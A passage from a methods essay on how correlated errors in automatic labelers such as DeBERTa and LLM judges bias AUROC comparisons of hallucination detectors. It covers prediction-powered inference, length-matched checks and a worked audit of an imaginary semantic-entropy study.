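The effect on AUROC depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose the labeler rejects 5%, 10% and 20% of the correct answers in the low, middle and high thirds and makes no other mistakes. A useless detector, which should have an AUROC of 0.5, would get about 0.53 if half the answers were hallucinated and about 0.59 if a tenth were. An error of 0.03 is small compared with many published gaps, but an error of 0.09 isn't.

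The full test with 150 answers in each group requires 900 human labels if half the answers are hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues have published a set of that size. Their 499 correct answers would give about 166 in each third, and their 401 hallucinated ones about 134. The three models that generated the answers have open weights, so another researcher could sample from them again, compute semantic entropy for each question and run the test without hiring annotators. The researcher should divide each model's answers into thirds separately, then combine the matching thirds across models. Otherwise, a difference between models, such as Mistral's longer answers, could look like a link between errors and scores.

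If a model is right 90% of the time, people would have to label about 4,500 randomly chosen answers to get 450 hallucinated ones. The researcher could instead have them check a larger share of the answers that the labeler marked as hallucinated, but would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Error rates can look flat even when the labels are unsafe, because the sample may be too small or the annotators may make the same errors as the labeler. A flat result for semantic entropy also doesn't imply a flat result for perplexity, because the two detectors rank the answers differently.

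The same human labels can also be used to compute an AUROC directly, without the labeler. With 900 labels, equal groups and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.016. With 300 labels it is about 0.028, which is too large to separate most competing detectors. The thirds are useful alongside this AUROC because they show which labeler errors cause a difference.

### Combining human and automatic labels

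A researcher with 300 human labels and thousands of automatic ones doesn't have to choose between them. Prediction-powered inference uses the small sample to estimate how far the automatic labels are off and then corrects for it. The version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends for comparing models can be written as

estimate = H + λ(L_rest − L_sample).

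The estimated hallucination rate is H + λ(L_rest − L_sample), where H is the share of the sample that people mark as hallucinated, L_sample is the share that the automatic labeler marks in the same sample, and L_rest is the share it marks among the other answers. The weight λ controls how much the automatic labels influence the estimate. If people mark 30% of the sample and the labeler marks 40% of it and 42% of the rest, then λ = 1 gives 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. If the sample is random, the labeler's ten-point excess cancels, whatever caused it. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as using the human labels alone, apart from the error in estimating λ itself.

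The same method works for AUROC, with three AUROCs in place of the three shares. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.71 under the human labels, 0.84 under the automatic labels for the same answers and 0.85 under the automatic labels for the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.71 + (0.85 − 0.84) = 0.72. This corrects for shared errors as well as random ones, because the human labels are used to estimate the whole difference between the true AUROC and the AUROC measured with automatic labels.

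A simpler correction fails on exactly the errors that matter here. If a researcher knows only the labeler's overall error shares, a and b, the formula for random errors can be turned around:

corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5)/(1 − a − b).

In the earlier example where the labeler rejects every long correct answer, a = 0 and b = 1/3. A detector that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.50 but a measured AUROC of 0.83. The formula should lower the measured value to 0.50, but instead raises it to 1.00, the score of a perfect detector.

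Existing tools don't fit this problem exactly. Arawjo's software, evalstats, includes a corrected Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is equivalent to AUROC. But the test compares judged scores between two known groups, such as two user interfaces. With a hallucination detector, the scores are known, but it is uncertain which group each answer belongs to. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) is closer in purpose.

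Medical researchers face the same problem when they test programs that guess from patients' records who has a disease, because experts can check only some of the records. *ssROC* (2023) uses the checked records to estimate the probability of disease at each score the program gives. It then computes the program's error rates from the unchecked records, using these probabilities in place of labels. An earlier paper, *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (2017), reports that a two-step method of this kind is more precise in large samples than using the checked records alone, if the model is correctly specified. Applied to hallucinations, the method needs no automatic labeler. A researcher could also estimate the probability in the first step from both the score and an automatic label. The label would then count for less at scores where it is often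 wrong.

These methods can add only a limited amount of information to a small set of human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for estimating accuracy, automatic labels can multiply the effective size of the human sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. In the human check in *The Illusion of Progress*, ρ² was about 0.55 for the judge and 0.06 for ROUGE-L. The 200 human labels would therefore be equivalent to at most about 440 if combined with unlimited judge labels, and at most about 212 if combined with unlimited ROUGE-L labels. That sample deliberately included many disagreements, so the limits would probably be higher for a random one. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not to use it if ρ² is below 0.2.

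Adding a judge's verdicts can at most double the effective size of the human-labelled sample when the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model is right. A judge that can see the reference has an easier task than the model, so its agreement rate will often be higher than the model's accuracy, but this becomes harder as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, the limit applies even to a judge with 93% agreement. Practical gains tend to be smaller than this limit. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human annotations with a judge's verdicts on search results and reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 49 human annotations would have achieved.

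Researchers also need a human-labeled sample for each model they study, because a judge's accuracy can differ between models. Fiedler tested two judges on biology questions, scoring each by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. One of them, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, a correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high apparent confidence.

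### Checks that don't need annotators

Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious overlap, but different models share many misconceptions. Giving the labeler evidence that the detector lacks, such as search results or a reliable document, probably helps more. A judge that can read when a city was founded doesn't have to rely on its own memory, which may contain the same error as the answering model's. The evidence can still be wrong or missing, so a person still needs to check the labeler. Santilli and colleagues also warn of less visible links. When a detector uses the confidence that a model states in words, the judge might respond to the same vocabulary or style.

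To check for the influence of length, a researcher can use an answer's word count as a baseline detector. If it does nearly as well as the proposed method, the labels or the method may depend on length. The researcher can't tell which from this baseline, because length can also be a real sign of error.

A length-matched comparison goes further by counting only pairs of answers with similar lengths. In the example with long and short answers, every long answer is labeled hallucinated, so the only usable pairs are among the short ones. The length detector ties on all of them and gets 0.50, its true AUROC. The detector whose true AUROC of 0.70 was measured as 0.63 gets 0.70 again. But the comparison drops all the long answers and any real information that length carries. It measures what a detector adds beyond length, which may be less than its full value to a user.

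Correcting the judge itself for length is harder without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that a judge's preference for long texts can't be distinguished from a real difference in quality using the data alone, so the correction depends on an assumption, which can be tested with a few trusted labels. Among 15 judges, the preference was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a test of one judge is weak evidence about another.

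Tasks with exact answers don't need a judge, but they leave out most factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues also use two tests in which the researcher creates the label. One mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones and checks whether the detector gives the unanswerable ones higher scores. The other shuffles some of the words in a passage and checks whether the score rises with the share of words moved. Both tests rule out labeling errors, but neither measures whether an answer is false. Answer length did very well on the shuffled passages, so it can respond to a damaged prompt even when labeling errors don't inflate its results.

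### An audit of an imaginary study

Suppose a team tests semantic entropy on 5,000 full-sentence trivia answers from one model. The team uses DeBERTa, an entailment model, both to group the sampled answers by meaning and to label an answer as hallucinated if the reference doesn't entail it. The team reports an AUROC of 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for perplexity, and concludes that accounting for meaning improves detection.

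In this example with invented numbers, an auditor has people check 900 random answers for factual correctness, and they find 540 correct and 360 hallucinated. The auditor also has a judge from another developer label the same answers, giving it the question, the reference and search results. The table shows the judge's errors in each third of the semantic entropy scores.

| Labeler and error | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
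|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, correct answers rejected (of 180) | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| DeBERTa, hallucinated answers accepted (of 120) | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge, correct answers rejected (of 180) | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Judge, hallucinated answers accepted (of 120) | 10 | 9 | 11 |

DeBERTa rejects 10% of the correct answers with low scores and 40% of those with high scores, a gap of seven standard errors. The judge's rates differ by less than one. Now suppose that both detectors have a true AUROC of 0.74, that semantic entropy is roughly normally distributed in each group and that the labelers' errors are unrelated to perplexity. The measured AUROCs would then be approximately these:

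| Detector | DeBERTa labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC is almost right under the DeBERTa labels because the shared errors raise it about as much as the other errors lower it. The shared errors don't raise perplexity's AUROC, so semantic entropy's reported lead of 0.09 comes entirely from the labels. An auditor who checked only whether semantic entropy's AUROC was too high would have missed the problem.

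The team should make these changes:

- State that the labels are meant to record factual correctness, which strict entailment doesn't measure, and say how refusals count.
- Use the judge's labels for the main comparison, with the model, prompt and threshold fixed in advance. The DeBERTa results can stay as a second column.
- Publish the human labels, the annotators' instructions and the error rates by thirds for every detector. A single kappa would hide the pattern in the table.
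- Report the gap between the detectors under the human labels, with a confidence interval. With 900 answers its standard error is at most about 0.025, provided the two scores aren't negatively related, which is small enough to cast serious doubt on a lead of 0.09. Combining the human labels with the judge's labels for the other 4,100 answers could narrow the interval.
- Add answer length as a baseline and a length-matched comparison.
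- Keep the labels fixed and replace DeBERTa with another model for grouping the samples. If semantic entropy loses its lead under the DeBERTa labels but does equally well under the human ones, the shared model is the likely cause.
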